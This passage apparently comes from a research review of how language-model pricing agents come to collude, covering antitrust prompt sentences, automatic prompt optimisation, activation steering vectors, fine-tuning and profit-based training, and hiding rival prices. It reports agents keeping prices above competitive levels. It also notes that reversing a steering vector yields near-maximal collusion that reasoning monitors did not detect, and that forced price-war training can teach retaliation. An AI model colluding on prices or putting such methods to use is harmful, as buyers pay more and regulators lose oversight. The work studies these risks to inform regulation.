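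Only the comparison between the small DeepSeek model and GPT-5.4 changes the model while keeping the prompts, the market and the opening prices the same. The price rose with one model and fell with the other, so the result depends on the model. The small model's trouble with simple goals suggests that capability is the reason. But the two models also differ in developer and training, and Riemer and colleagues report no antitrust-prompt results for a model in between.

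In general, a model's capability does not reliably predict the prices it charges. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues argue in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a report for the consultancy Keystone, that more advanced models are less likely to overcharge. They tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models newer than GPT-4, with a plain profit prompt that included P1's line against undermining profitability. They ran each model eight times for 3,000 periods. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, prices fell to the Nash level within 500 to 700 periods. With GPT-4o, prices took longer to fall and sometimes did not reach that level. But GPT-5.2, a still newer model, charged well above the Nash price in Fish and colleagues' 300-period runs with P1.

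Run length may explain part of that difference. A 300-period run with o3-mini would have ended before prices reached the competitive level. Riemer and colleagues average over all 300 periods, while Keppo and colleagues report the price after it has settled. The small DeepSeek model's run could also have ended too early, and its high average under the antitrust sentence may include a long period of trial and error.

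There is less evidence about the effect of wording. Within each of the two models that Riemer and colleagues tested, the three antitrust prompts gave similar results. All three gave 1.474 with GPT-5.4, and they gave between 1.900 and 2.068 with the small model, where the margins of error overlap. Adding detail to the prompt therefore mattered less than changing the model. But all three prompts share the same core sentence, and none describes what competitive pricing would look like. Neither Riemer and colleagues nor Keppo and colleagues tested their instructions with several versions of the profit goal, as Garra did with his remedies. Keppo and colleagues tested their instruction only on GPT-5-mini. Testing it on the DeepSeek model from their main experiments too could have separated the effect of the wording from that of the model.

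A conflict with the profit goal might also explain the differing results, since every agent was told both to maximise profit and to avoid collusion. The conflict is limited, because a seller at the Nash price gives up only the extra profit that comes from mutual restraint. If the small DeepSeek model had put profit first and ignored the antitrust sentence, its price and profit would have stayed the same. Instead its price rose and its profit fell, which served neither goal. GPT-5-mini went to the other extreme and gave up nine tenths of even the competitive profit. Given the same prompt as the small DeepSeek model, GPT-5.4 met both demands. The conflict therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may contribute. A test would have to keep the model and the antitrust sentence fixed and change only the priority given to the profit goal.

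Riemer and colleagues also started their agents at the competitive price, while Keppo and colleagues let theirs choose an opening price. If a model takes "avoid collusion" as a reason not to raise its price, the first group would stay near 1.47. The second group would have no set starting price and could end up anywhere, including near cost. This explanation would fit both OpenAI models, though not the small DeepSeek model. Running both instructions on all three models, with and without the competitive start, would show how much each difference matters.

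For now, a firm cannot infer how an antitrust sentence will affect its own agent from a result with another model, even a closely related one. *Oversight is Not Compliance* found similar differences between models when it tested supervision during the market rather than a sentence in the prompt. The most effective kind of supervision varied by model, and GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller version of GPT-5.4, stayed above the competitive level under every kind.

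### Why a firm might leave the sentence out

If the sentence works as well as it did with GPT-5.4, each seller's profit falls by 9%, from about 24.6 to 22.3. Both sellers adopted the sentence in these experiments, so this figure doesn't apply to a firm that adopts it alone.

When two sellers both charge a steady 1.669, each earns 29.5. If one adds the sentence and drops to the Nash price, it earns 30.0 as long as its rival keeps charging 1.669, but the rival's profit falls to 19.4. If the rival then lowers its price to the Nash level too, both earn 22.3. A firm has a reason to leave the sentence out if it foresees this response, and may otherwise remove it once profits fall.

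A firm also does not need to write anything incriminating to benefit from high prices. With the small DeepSeek model, the plain profit prompt produced 72% of the profit gain from an explicit order to collude.

Fear of prosecution might still persuade firms to add the antitrust instruction, since it would look good in court. Riemer and colleagues point out that an investigator looking for intent would naturally start with the prompt, and in their experiment the prompt forbade collusion while customers paid 1.900. If the law treated the instruction as a defence, a firm whose agent overcharges could be better protected than before. The instruction would be more useful as one part of a duty to keep prices competitive, with the firm responsible for checking that the instruction works on its model.

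### Checking what a prompt contains

Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to modify their prompts in this way, and that an enforcer may be unable to verify that they have. They consider monitoring and verification impractical at present.

A system prompt is text on the firm's own computers or in its account with a model provider. The firm can change it from one period to the next without anyone outside the firm being able to tell. Outsiders also cannot infer from prices whether the prompt contains an antitrust sentence. A price of 1.474 could come from an agent that has the sentence or from one that competes without it, and a price of 1.900 could come from an agent that has the sentence but misapplies it.

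The system prompt is only part of what the model reads. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study, for example, set prices partly from their own notes. An inspector who found an antitrust instruction in the system prompt would still have to read the notes. The inspector would also need to know which model the firm was using, because the same instruction has opposite effects on different models.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose requiring firms that use language models for pricing to disclose their prompts, whether their agents can see competitors' information, and whether the agents operate independently or alongside other agents. Disclosure would at least create a record, and a firm that disclosed one prompt and ran another would be lying to a regulator, which is easier to prosecute than tacit collusion. The prompt's effects would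 still need testing, so Jain and Kiran also want firms to simulate their markets under several phrasings of the prompt before they deploy an agent.

### Ordinary business language

A rule on prompts would have to cover more than mentions of collusion, because the contrast between P1 and P2 showed that harmless-sounding phrases can raise prices too. Jain and Kiran, two software engineers writing in a personal capacity, claim that language about efficiency is a particular risk.

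In one experiment, Google's Gemini made the decisions for two firms over ten rounds. Each firm made two products and chose how much of each to produce, and the market price depended on the total supply. One prompt used combative phrases such as "dominate the market" and "aggressive tactics". The other referred to "efficient decision-making" and balancing supply and demand. With the efficiency prompt, the firms had completely divided the market after two rounds, each concentrating on one product. With the combative prompt, they had partly specialised by the fifth round.

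Jain and Kiran suggest that combative wording leaves the agent to choose among many tactics, while efficiency wording points directly to dividing the market. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. They do not report how often they repeated it. The two prompts differ in goal as well as tone, since one asks the agent to profit by outperforming its competitor and the other does not mention the competitor. Specialising need not be collusion if each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than the other firm can, and the article does not describe the firms' costs. The agents also chose quantities, not prices.

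The practical worry remains despite these criticisms, because Fish and colleagues' experiments support it with many more runs. A regulator could ban the word "collude" from prompts, but could hardly ban "efficiency" or "profitability".

### When software writes the prompt

People wrote all the prompts discussed so far. Firms increasingly use one language model to improve another's instructions by trying a prompt, reading the results and revising it. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied how this process affects prices.

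Tian, a researcher at the Japanese company Sakana AI, set up duopolies in which each agent sold one product and saw its own costs, sales and profits but only its rival's price. Customers' sensitivity to price changed gradually, so that the agents could not simply settle on one price. Both agents received the same additional guidance, which was initially "no extra instruction". After a set of markets had run, another language model read the complete records of both sellers, including their notes, and rewrote the guidance. Tian told this model to write general advice without figures for particular markets, and forbade it to use the guidance as a secret channel between the sellers. The guidance went through three rounds of revision.

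Before any revision, prices were above the competitive level but unstable, and only the two sellers' combined profits were collusive. After the revisions, prices were steadier and the sellers shared the profit more evenly. The revised guidance recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding identical prices and finding out how much the market would bear. Agents with this guidance behaved similarly in new markets with different demand.

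Total profit did not change significantly in any round, so the study does not show that optimised prompts make collusion more lucrative. The evidence for better coordination is that the gap between each seller's profit and what it would earn under monopoly pricing was smaller after the third revision than at the start (p = 0.03). A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but Tian compared several rounds on two measures, which makes one such result weaker evidence.

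The two sellers also shared guidance written by a model that could read both firms' private sales and profits. Real competitors should not have this arrangement, which resembles pooling confidential data through shared pricing software, a practice antitrust law can already cover. The result might be different if each firm had its own optimiser with access only to that firm's records. For example, an optimiser working for one seller might find that undercutting is profitable.

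Automatic revision may undo an antitrust instruction, and disclosure cannot easily solve this problem. If the instruction is in the part of the prompt that the optimiser can rewrite, an optimiser set to maximise profit may remove it or add advice that cancels it. Tian did not start from a prompt with such an instruction, so nobody knows how long one would last. A firm could put the instruction where the optimiser cannot change it, but the optimiser could still add advice around it, and the prompt that the firm disclosed in January might be very different from the one in use in March.

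As Tian notes, however, the revised guidance is in plain language. An inspector who found two competitors' agents working from advice to keep a stable discount and avoid identical prices would have something specific to ask the firms about. The simple profit prompt that led GPT-4 to high prices contains no such clue.

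## Experiments that alter the model itself

A sentence about antitrust in the prompt works only if the model can work out how to apply it, and the small DeepSeek model that charged 1.900 when given one apparently could not. Researchers can avoid relying on wording by changing the model itself, either by shifting its internal activations while it runs or by training it further. Shifting the activations lowered the same model's price to 1.494, two cents above the Nash price. There is less evidence on training, and most of it comes from experiments with other aims.

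### How to build a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 28 layers, with 3,584 numbers per word in each. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that software adds to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in one direction. Riemer and colleagues built theirs from the agents' own pricing record:

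1. They ran ten duopolies for 300 periods each with the plain profit prompt.
2. They went back to every period, restarted the market from there ten times and let each restart run for ten more periods. The average profit gain across the restarts estimates how collusive the market was about to become.
3. They looked for periods in which an agent's reasoning and price had changed this estimate most. They kept the 50 largest moves towards collusion and the 50 largest towards competition, leaving out the first two rounds, which always had an outsized effect.
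4. They ran the written reasoning from those periods through the model again and averaged the activations over the words of each piece of reasoning.
5. They subtracted the competitive averages from the collusive ones.

The last step gives the vector

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{collusive}}-h_i^{\text{competitive}}\right),$$

where each $h$ is the averaged activation for one example. The researchers scaled $v$ to length 1. Then, while the agent wrote its reasoning and its price, they replaced each activation $h$ at layer 18 with $h+m\,v$. The number $m$ is the dose. A positive dose pushes the agent towards collusion and a negative one towards competition. They also tried layers 0, 12 and 26, but prices followed the dose most closely at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through the model.

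The paper's appendix describes the third step differently, as choosing the 50 periods with the highest expected profit gain and the 50 with the lowest. This matters because prices that were already high can give a period a high expected profit gain, whatever the agent's reasoning. Profit gain is also low when prices are far above the monopoly level, so some of the "competitive" examples may have come from agents that charged too much. Judging by the results, there were too few of these to spoil the vector.

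### What the dose did to prices

Riemer and colleagues steered both sellers in the standard duopoly and did 20 runs at each dose. The collusion index in the table is calculated from the sellers' prices.

| Dose | Average price | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| −35 | 1.506 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| −15 | 1.529 | 0.12 | 0.162 |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.442 |
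| +15 | 1.675 | 0.45 | 0.400 |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.59 | 0.625 |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.65 | 0.781 |

Both measures fall together, unlike with the antitrust sentence. Most of the price drop occurs in the first step, from 0 to −15. Prices also vary less between runs. The margins of error imply a spread of about 0.03 at −50, compared with 0.15 without steering.

However, these markets also opened close to the Nash price, so the vector may only have kept the agents near the opening price. GPT-5.4's result with the antitrust sentence has the same weakness. The researchers did not start steered agents at a high price, or force a price cut on them to see whether they would punish it.

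### More sellers, other price scales and other models

A rule might apply to only some of the sellers in a market, so Riemer and colleagues tested markets where the other sellers were unsteered. They report how closely the average price followed the dose across the seven doses, with 1 meaning that the price rose exactly in step.

| Sellers steered | Correlation of price with dose | p-value |
|---|---|---|
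| 1 of 2 | 0.87 | 0.011 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.208 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.016 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.003 |

The paper concludes that steering still works when only some of the agents receive it. That holds when one of two sellers is steered, but when one of three is steered, the relation could easily be chance. The correlations also don't measure how far prices moved. Unsteered agents in the three-seller market charged only 1.551, so there was less overcharge to remove.

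The paper also calls the method robust to the price scale, but the evidence is again weaker for prices than for profits. When the researchers raised the unit cost from 1 to 3.2, prices and profits still followed the dose closely. At a cost of 10 with both sellers steered, profits followed the dose (correlation 0.86), but prices, which matter to buyers, followed it only loosely (0.46, p = 0.30). The paper also lists a benchmark Nash price of 10.49 at this cost, but its demand formula implies 14.73, because multiplying the scale by ten should multiply every price by ten. The error would not change the correlations directly, but if the researchers drew the opening prices around 10.49, those markets started close to cost.

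The researchers reused the same examples of reasoning to compute a new vector for each of five other models, all Qwen-3, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. At a dose of −50, the models charged between 1.480 and 1.575. Price followed the dose clearly in the four larger models but not in the smallest. The 14-billion-parameter model charged 1.569, so buyers paid about 10 cents more than under competition, but the sellers' profit gain was zero.

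### The same vector in reverse

At a steering strength of +50, the sellers' profit gain was 0.781, the highest in any of the paper's duopoly experiments. Explicitly ordering the agents to collude had produced a gain of 0.611 at a slightly higher price. Two sellers who both charged a steady 1.766 would reach 0.85, so the steered agents came close to the maximum gain at their price. Other language models that read the agents' reasoning detected no difference between the steering strengths.

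Anyone who can steer an agent towards competition can steer it towards collusion by reversing the sign of the steering vector. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can also leave the vector out. It would have an incentive to, because average profit was 27.4 without steering and 22.5 with steering at −50. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions are lightweight and easy to apply, and that an approved one would have to be hard to reverse.

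A firm that rents a model over the internet has no access to its activations, so the model's provider would have to add the vector. The firm could not then remove it, though it could move to another provider. The provider would also have to limit the steering to pricing tasks. The paper warns that steering too strongly can make a model's output incoherent or damage its general abilities.

### Training on worked examples

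Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers show the model many inputs, each paired with the right answer, and adjust the weights until it gives similar answers. To teach competitive pricing, they could use sales records from a simulated market as the inputs and, as the answer to each, the price that would earn the most if the rival's price stayed the same. They can calculate this price because they wrote the market's demand formula.

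There seems to be no published test of exactly this. The closest is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, in which Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on short economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate. They trained one version, *homo economicus*, on choices calculated to maximize a player's own payoff, and another, *homo moralis*, on the choices of a player who also asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The training sets were small and included the reasoning behind the choices. They then put the fine-tuned models into a repeated pricing duopoly.

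| Model | Price under a prompt that implicitly encourages collusion | Price under a prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the training | Close to monopoly | Slightly above Nash |
| *Homo economicus* | Moderately above Nash | At Nash |
| *Homo moralis* | Above Nash, lowest of the three | Well below Nash |

Both kinds of training lowered prices under both prompts, although the models were trained on other games. The moral agent changed its price least when the prompt changed. But neither trained version stayed at the Nash price under the prompt that favoured collusion, so training reduced the influence of the prompt's wording but did not remove it.

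The moral agent's low prices are puzzling. A seller who asks which price would be best if both sellers charged it, and who counts only the sellers' profits, should choose the monopoly price. Perhaps the agent also considered the customers, or perhaps training on games about trust and fairness made it more generous. If so, it did not learn to compete. Its prices were also below Nash, which would give a firm a reason to reject it. A firm would be more likely to accept the self-interested version, which charged the Nash price under the competitive prompt.

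### Training on a seller's own profit

In reinforcement learning, the model tries prices, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to choose the ones that earned more, without being given the right price. A firm would naturally use its own profit as the reward, and the worry is that an agent trained this way could learn that high prices are profitable.

Tran and Yu trained the small Qwen3-0.6B agents from their forced-cut test in this way, using the standard duopoly in episodes of 16 periods. After each batch, they compared profits across eight parallel sessions and made the agents more likely to choose prices that had done better than the group's average. In the patient version, each price was credited with the agent's profit in that period and all later ones, with a weight that shrank by a tenth each period. In the short-sighted version, only the current period's profit counted.

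Before training, the agent charged about 7.40 on average, a price at which almost nobody buys. The table shows the prices two copies of the trained agent charged when paired with each other, in the first run of each kind.

| Rival during training | Patient reward | Short-sighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| A program that repeats the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.48 |
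| A program that keeps undercutting | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Training the agent on its own profit did not raise prices when it learned against itself. Prices fell to about the Nash level within 50 rounds of training, even with a patient reward. High prices appeared only when the reward was patient and the training rival either responded to the agent's prices or kept returning to the monopoly price after a cut. All three patient runs against the copying program ended at 2.00. Seven of nine runs against the undercutting program kept prices well above Nash, but in the other two, copies of the agent undercut each other to cost or below. A larger Qwen model that had learned high prices against the copying program also dropped below the Nash price when it played against a copy of itself.

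The competitive result is only partly reassuring, because the agent had learned a fixed markup. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, it still added 0.50 to its cost, where the Nash markup is 4.73, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. A similarly fixed rule had the opposite effect in their simulated asset market, where two traders earn the most if both hold back their orders. Trained against itself, the agent settled on ordering exactly the asset's value. This rule earned as much as a cartel would in one market, but was far more competitive than Nash in another with half as much background trading. Learning stops once all the parallel sessions agree, so an agent can get stuck on whatever simple number did well first.

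Training can also teach retaliation. A price war would have made the undercutting program stop for ten periods and earned the agent about 5% more than the best alternative. But the agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities per run, and none adopted it. The researchers then replaced one in ten of the agents' answers with a price war and rewarded it as if the agent had chosen it. The agents learned to respond with a price war in all four runs, but copies of the agent then made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only one. A developer who wanted agents to enforce high prices could use this method, but its results have been unreliable so far.

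Older learning algorithms also often end up competing when they learn from profit. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, ten runs each, in the market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached the competitive range. UCB favours prices whose possible profit is still uncertain, and two UCB sellers paired together kept their prices near the ceiling. Algorithms given only their own profits as feedback needed between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 periods take more than eleven years. A firm would therefore have to do most of this training in simulation, where the designer chooses the rivals.

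These results weaken the claim that profit training always leads to high prices, but they do not show that training a leading model this way is safe. Tran and Yu trained models of at most 4 billion parameters, which began with absurd prices and ignored their rivals. GPT-5.2 matches price cuts without any profit training. An agent trained for long-run profit against such a rival would be in much the same position as the agent that faced the copying program.

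### What the reward would have to be

No firm would keep an agent for long if it were rewarded for low prices, because the lowest price a seller can charge without a loss is its cost, which leaves no profit. Rewarding the total benefit to buyers and sellers has the same problem, because in this market that total is also highest when both sellers charge their cost.

A reward for staying close to the Nash price avoids this, and a regulator or developer can calculate that price in a simulation. In a real market, they would need to know each seller's costs and how customers respond to prices. The agent might also learn the number 1.47 instead of the rule behind it, as the small Qwen model learned to add 0.50. To prevent that, training would have to vary the costs, the demand, the currency, the number of sellers and the opening prices.

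The most promising reward in these experiments is the seller's own profit in the current period, which in effect trains the agent to ignore future profits. This reward needs no estimate of the Nash price, and it led to prices between 1.47 and 1.50 against all three training rivals.

A related standard uses hindsight. A seller has "swap regret" if, for example, it would have earned more by charging 1.70 in every period in which it charged 1.90, with its rival's prices unchanged. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that, in a market where the cheaper seller takes all, two sellers whose swap regret disappears can earn no more on average than they would by pricing one step above cost. A weaker test, which checks only whether one fixed price would have done better throughout, still permits high prices. A developer could train an agent to reduce its swap regret, but would need a good estimate of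 how much the agent would have sold at the prices it did not charge.

Whether a firm would want a short-sighted agent, trained on current profit, depends on its rival. If the rival charges 2.00 and ignores price cuts, as the agents trained against the copying program did, the demand formula gives a seller 33.3 per period for also charging 2.00 and 43.7 for charging its best reply of 1.69. The short-sighted agent is then more profitable, and a firm might adopt it without any rule. But against a rival that copies its prices, the short-sighted agent in Tran and Yu's training earned 1.07 times the Nash profit, while the patient one earned 1.51 times. A firm facing such a rival would earn almost a third less with the short-sighted agent.

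Firms are therefore most likely to refuse competitive training in markets where rivals respond to each other, which are also the markets where it would help buyers most. A rule that binds every seller would remove the fear of being the only one to compete, but sellers would still earn more collectively without the rule. A firm can pursue that extra profit without retraining a model by letting software revise the prompt, as Tian did.

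### Whether training is harder to undo

Riemer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might be more durable than steering, but would need more data and computing and carry more risk of changing unrelated abilities. They did not test this. A firm using an open model can undo such training by downloading the original weights again. Tran and Yu trained small add-on sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, which a firm can remove as easily as a steering vector.

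If a provider hosts the trained model and withholds the original, the firm cannot restore the old weights, but it still writes the prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B agents. Twelve agents that had charged 2.00 without the line charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90% of periods with it. When the line gave 1.70, one of them charged a median of 1.69. A high reference price might similarly raise a competitive agent's price, although the 19 included none of the agents that had learned to charge about 1.50 against their own copies. Anyone who trains a model to compete would need to test it with such lines in the prompt, because a firm could add one after training.

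## Experiments that hide rival prices or change who competes

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues simulated markets and varied what pricing agents could learn about rivals and what software those rivals used. Prices mostly fell, though seldom to the competitive level. A firm can change its own agent's prompt or model, but it has less control over these two conditions, since a platform or data supplier may provide the information about rivals, and rivals choose their own software.

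### One seller without its rival's prices

The main experiments used the standard duopoly and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The agents were given much the same information as Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, including both sellers' past prices. As in the GPT-5-mini tests, the prompt made each agent patient or short-sighted by stating a discount factor. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

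Keppo and colleagues ended a run early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, and they treat meeting this rule as the sign of sustained collusion. But the rule only tests whether prices stay close together, and short-sighted pairs also met it while charging the Nash price. Identifying collusion therefore also requires checking the price level.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price | Collusion index | Periods until the run ended |
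|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| Both patient, one without its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
| Patient agent and a fixed Q-learner | 1.506 | 2% | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | 0.24 | 1,000 |

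When one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices, the price fell by about an eighth. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the seller without data chose 1.60 in the second period, noting that it had no information about its rival, and kept that price. The informed seller tried 1.65 in period 7, but its rival did not follow. In period 41, the informed seller began testing 1.55, and it settled there after observing that its rival stayed at 1.60.

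By the demand formula, the informed seller then earned about 27.7 per period and the other 24.8, compared with 32.7 each if both had charged 1.80. The most profitable reply to 1.60 is 1.53, so the informed seller ended up charging close to what a seller interested only in current profit would charge. The other seller could have noticed the undercutting, because its sales must have dropped by about a sixth when its rival went from 1.65 to 1.55. But it had little reason to react, since its own best reply would have earned it only 3% more.

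This fits the theoretical prediction that a seller is more tempted to cut its price when its rival cannot see the cut. However, the final price depended mainly on the first guess of the seller without data. If that seller had picked 2.00 and stayed there, the informed seller's best reply would have been 1.69, and the average price would have been higher than with full data. The runs differed by less than a cent, so this model probably makes much the same guess every time, but another model might guess higher.

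With GPT-5-mini, hiding one seller's data lowered the price only from 57% to 42% above the Nash level, in five runs. Both prices are above the monopoly price, so the drop helped sellers as well as buyers and brought the market closer to the price a well-run cartel would charge. If the sellers held their average price steady, their profit gain would rise from 0.14 to 0.83.

Keppo and colleagues see their result as direct support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software. That settlement concerned non-public data about competitors, whereas their experiment withheld a record of a rival's posted prices. More importantly, it withheld the record from only one of the two sellers. The price fell because the other seller could still see what price to undercut, and a rule that hid prices from everyone would take that information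 away from it too.

### Hiding prices from every seller

Bichler and colleagues come closest to testing such a rule with language models. They put two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the standard duopoly, with instructions based on P1. They changed one feature of the set-up at a time and ran each version five times. When the agents had a full record that included rival prices, they charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index.

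At half the index, the price is about 1.70 and the sellers still keep most of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. Hiding prices therefore helped buyers a good deal but did not make the market competitive. Results varied widely between runs, and the researchers treat them as evidence about the mechanism, not as precise estimates.

Another experiment replaced the period-by-period record with a summary. For each price the agent had charged, the summary gave its average sales and profit and its rival's average price at the time. This comes closest to testing blurred rival prices, although it also blurred the agent's own results. The summary lowered prices about as much as hiding the rival's price did, and doing both lowered them further. When agents also chose a range of prices with a probability for each, and revised it only every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.13, or a price of about 1.53.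 Shortening the record without summarizing it did not lower prices.

The agents' notes changed in the same direction. Agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had the full record and could see rival prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and could not see those prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give agents delayed or aggregated data. Their experiments test aggregation but not delay, and no published study seems to have tested delayed prices with language models.

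### Algorithms that overcharge without looking

The economists Brown and MacKay have recommended that regulators prohibit pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan object that simple algorithms can reach high prices without any information about rivals.

They study "bandit" algorithms, which keep a running average of the profit from each price they have tried and choose the next price from those averages alone. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns β if both choose high and γ if both choose low. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing, with 1 > β > γ > 0. A seller that knew these payoffs and met its rival only once would choose the low price whatever its rival chose.

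Suppose both sellers run the same algorithm, with no random element. They start alike, so they choose the same first price, earn the same profit, and continue to match each other's prices in every later period. Neither ever undercuts the other. The high price has always earned β and the low price γ, so both settle on the high price. This may explain why two sellers using UCB, a bandit algorithm of this type, kept prices near the ceiling in Bichler and colleagues' tests.

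Randomness breaks the pattern because it sometimes makes the sellers choose different prices, which teaches each of them that undercutting is profitable. Douglas and colleagues prove that algorithms that never stop choosing at random do not collude in the long run. Algorithms whose randomness fades out sometimes do, depending on what happened early on. A little randomness, such as only in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough. Firms also have a reason to avoid permanent randomness, since it means regularly charging prices they know are less profitable.

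Language-model agents look most like the middle group. Their answers are partly random, but in many experiments they try various prices for a few dozen periods and then settle on one. If the comparison holds, the outcome of hiding rival prices from them would depend on what happens in those first few dozen periods.

Errors in estimating demand can also lead to high prices. Suppose a seller raises its price while its rival happens to do the same. The seller loses few customers, and if it ignores the rival's price, it concludes that customers care little about price and charges more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that rivals' prices can become linked in this way even when each seller experiments independently and there is no threat of punishment.

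Where prices settle can depend on whether sellers keep experimenting with them. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares sellers that include rivals' prices when estimating demand from noisy sales figures with sellers that do not. If no seller includes rivals' prices and the experiments become smaller over time, prices can end up almost anywhere. In three simulated runs of the same market, they finished near the competitive price, near the collusive price and in between. If the experiments never shrink, prices reach the competitive level on average, but the constant experimenting reduces the sellers' revenue.

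In this model, sellers that use rival prices reach the competitive level without that cost and earn more than competitors that ignore them. Each seller therefore prefers to use rival prices, and a rule that stopped all sellers from doing so could raise prices. But Wu and Zeevi assume that every seller maximises only its current revenue. Such a seller never keeps its price high to avoid a price war, so seeing rival prices cannot help it collude. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent like GPT-5.2, which matched its rival's price cuts in Tran and Yu's tests.

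### The undercutting that would be lost

Visible prices also help sellers compete. Bichler and colleagues measured this effect using older learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. When both algorithms used the rival's price, the market became competitive within 10,000 periods. When only one did, the median time was 50,000 periods, and when neither did, it was 600,000.

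Coin betting, an algorithm that uses rival prices, undercut a language model's high price until the model lowered it. Unit cost in this market was 0.10, and customers would pay up to 0.36. The algorithm stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging the high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. An algorithm without access to rival prices would have had to find the right discount by trial and error.

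A seller that cannot see its rival's prices can still earn more than one that can. Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini agents, one with the full record and one with summaries. When both saw rival prices, the market price averaged 0.356 in the last 100 periods, almost the maximum. When the agent with summaries could not see its rival's price, the average fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive range, which ends at 0.126. The agent without rival prices took 71% of the profit. It learned from its own sales that high prices sold well, because its rival kept returning to an even higher one. These are single runs, but they give reason to doubt that a seller without data will always stay passive, as it did in Keppo and colleagues' example.

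The case for hiding rival prices is strongest in markets where agents with full records already keep prices near the monopoly level. Prices were lower in both experiments that tried hiding them in such markets. In markets where a rival would otherwise undercut, hiding prices removes a source of competition, and a regulator may not know in advance which kind of market it faces.

A rule that hides rivals' prices from agents would also be hard to enforce when those prices are posted publicly. A platform can withhold its own data feed, but a seller can still read its competitor's web page, so an authority would have to inspect what each agent receives. Data suppliers are easier to regulate. Keppo and colleagues mention NielsenIQ, which sells detailed prices by shop and product to some clients and only category averages to others, and a regulator could limit that detail. But some data, such as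 records of rental contracts, contain both competitors' prices and what tenants are willing to pay, and restricting firms' data about consumers can harm consumers when firms compete.

### Different patience, software and model size

The other option is to change who competes. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, the price was 1.619, close to the midpoint (1.637) between the price with two patient agents and the price with two short-sighted ones. As in the theory, mixing the agents lowered the price mostly because one seller was short-sighted, not because the agents differed.

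In one detailed run, the patient seller settled at a price of 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60. The demand formula gives them profits of about 26.4 and 29.8. The short-sighted agent did better, but its owner would have earned about 32.7 by making it patient too. Since the owner writes the discount factor into the prompt, this difference in patience may not last.

Prices came closest to the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learner, the older type of trial-and-error algorithm. Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learners in pairs, then put one against a patient language model. The Q-learner either kept its trained rule fixed or continued learning. They suggest that the language model held its price steady to signal cooperation, and that the Q-learner could not interpret the signal. In one run the language model held its price at 1.59 "to maintain stability", then cut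 it to match the Q-learner's 1.51.

There are several reasons to doubt that different types of software generally prevent high prices:

- Because these runs never met the convergence criterion, the prices of 1.506 and 1.583 are the lower of the two sellers' prices in period 1,000, averaged over the runs. The other figures are averages of both sellers.
- The Q-learners may have had too little training. Their share of random choices shrank by 0.4% per period, which, if the paper gives the figure correctly, adds up to only about 250 random choices. A Q-learner needs a rule for every pair of prices from the previous period, and a grid of just 15 prices has 225 pairs.
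- A change of partner may matter more than a change of software. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that when Q-learners with fixed rules met Q-learners from other training runs, coordination fell by 80%. Keppo and colleagues' fixed Q-learner also faced a partner it had not trained with, and they did not pair it with an unfamiliar Q-learner for comparison.

A simple algorithm can also make collusion easier. Bichler and colleagues tested a program that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a period without one. The language model matched the program's price from period 3 onward. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the program always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

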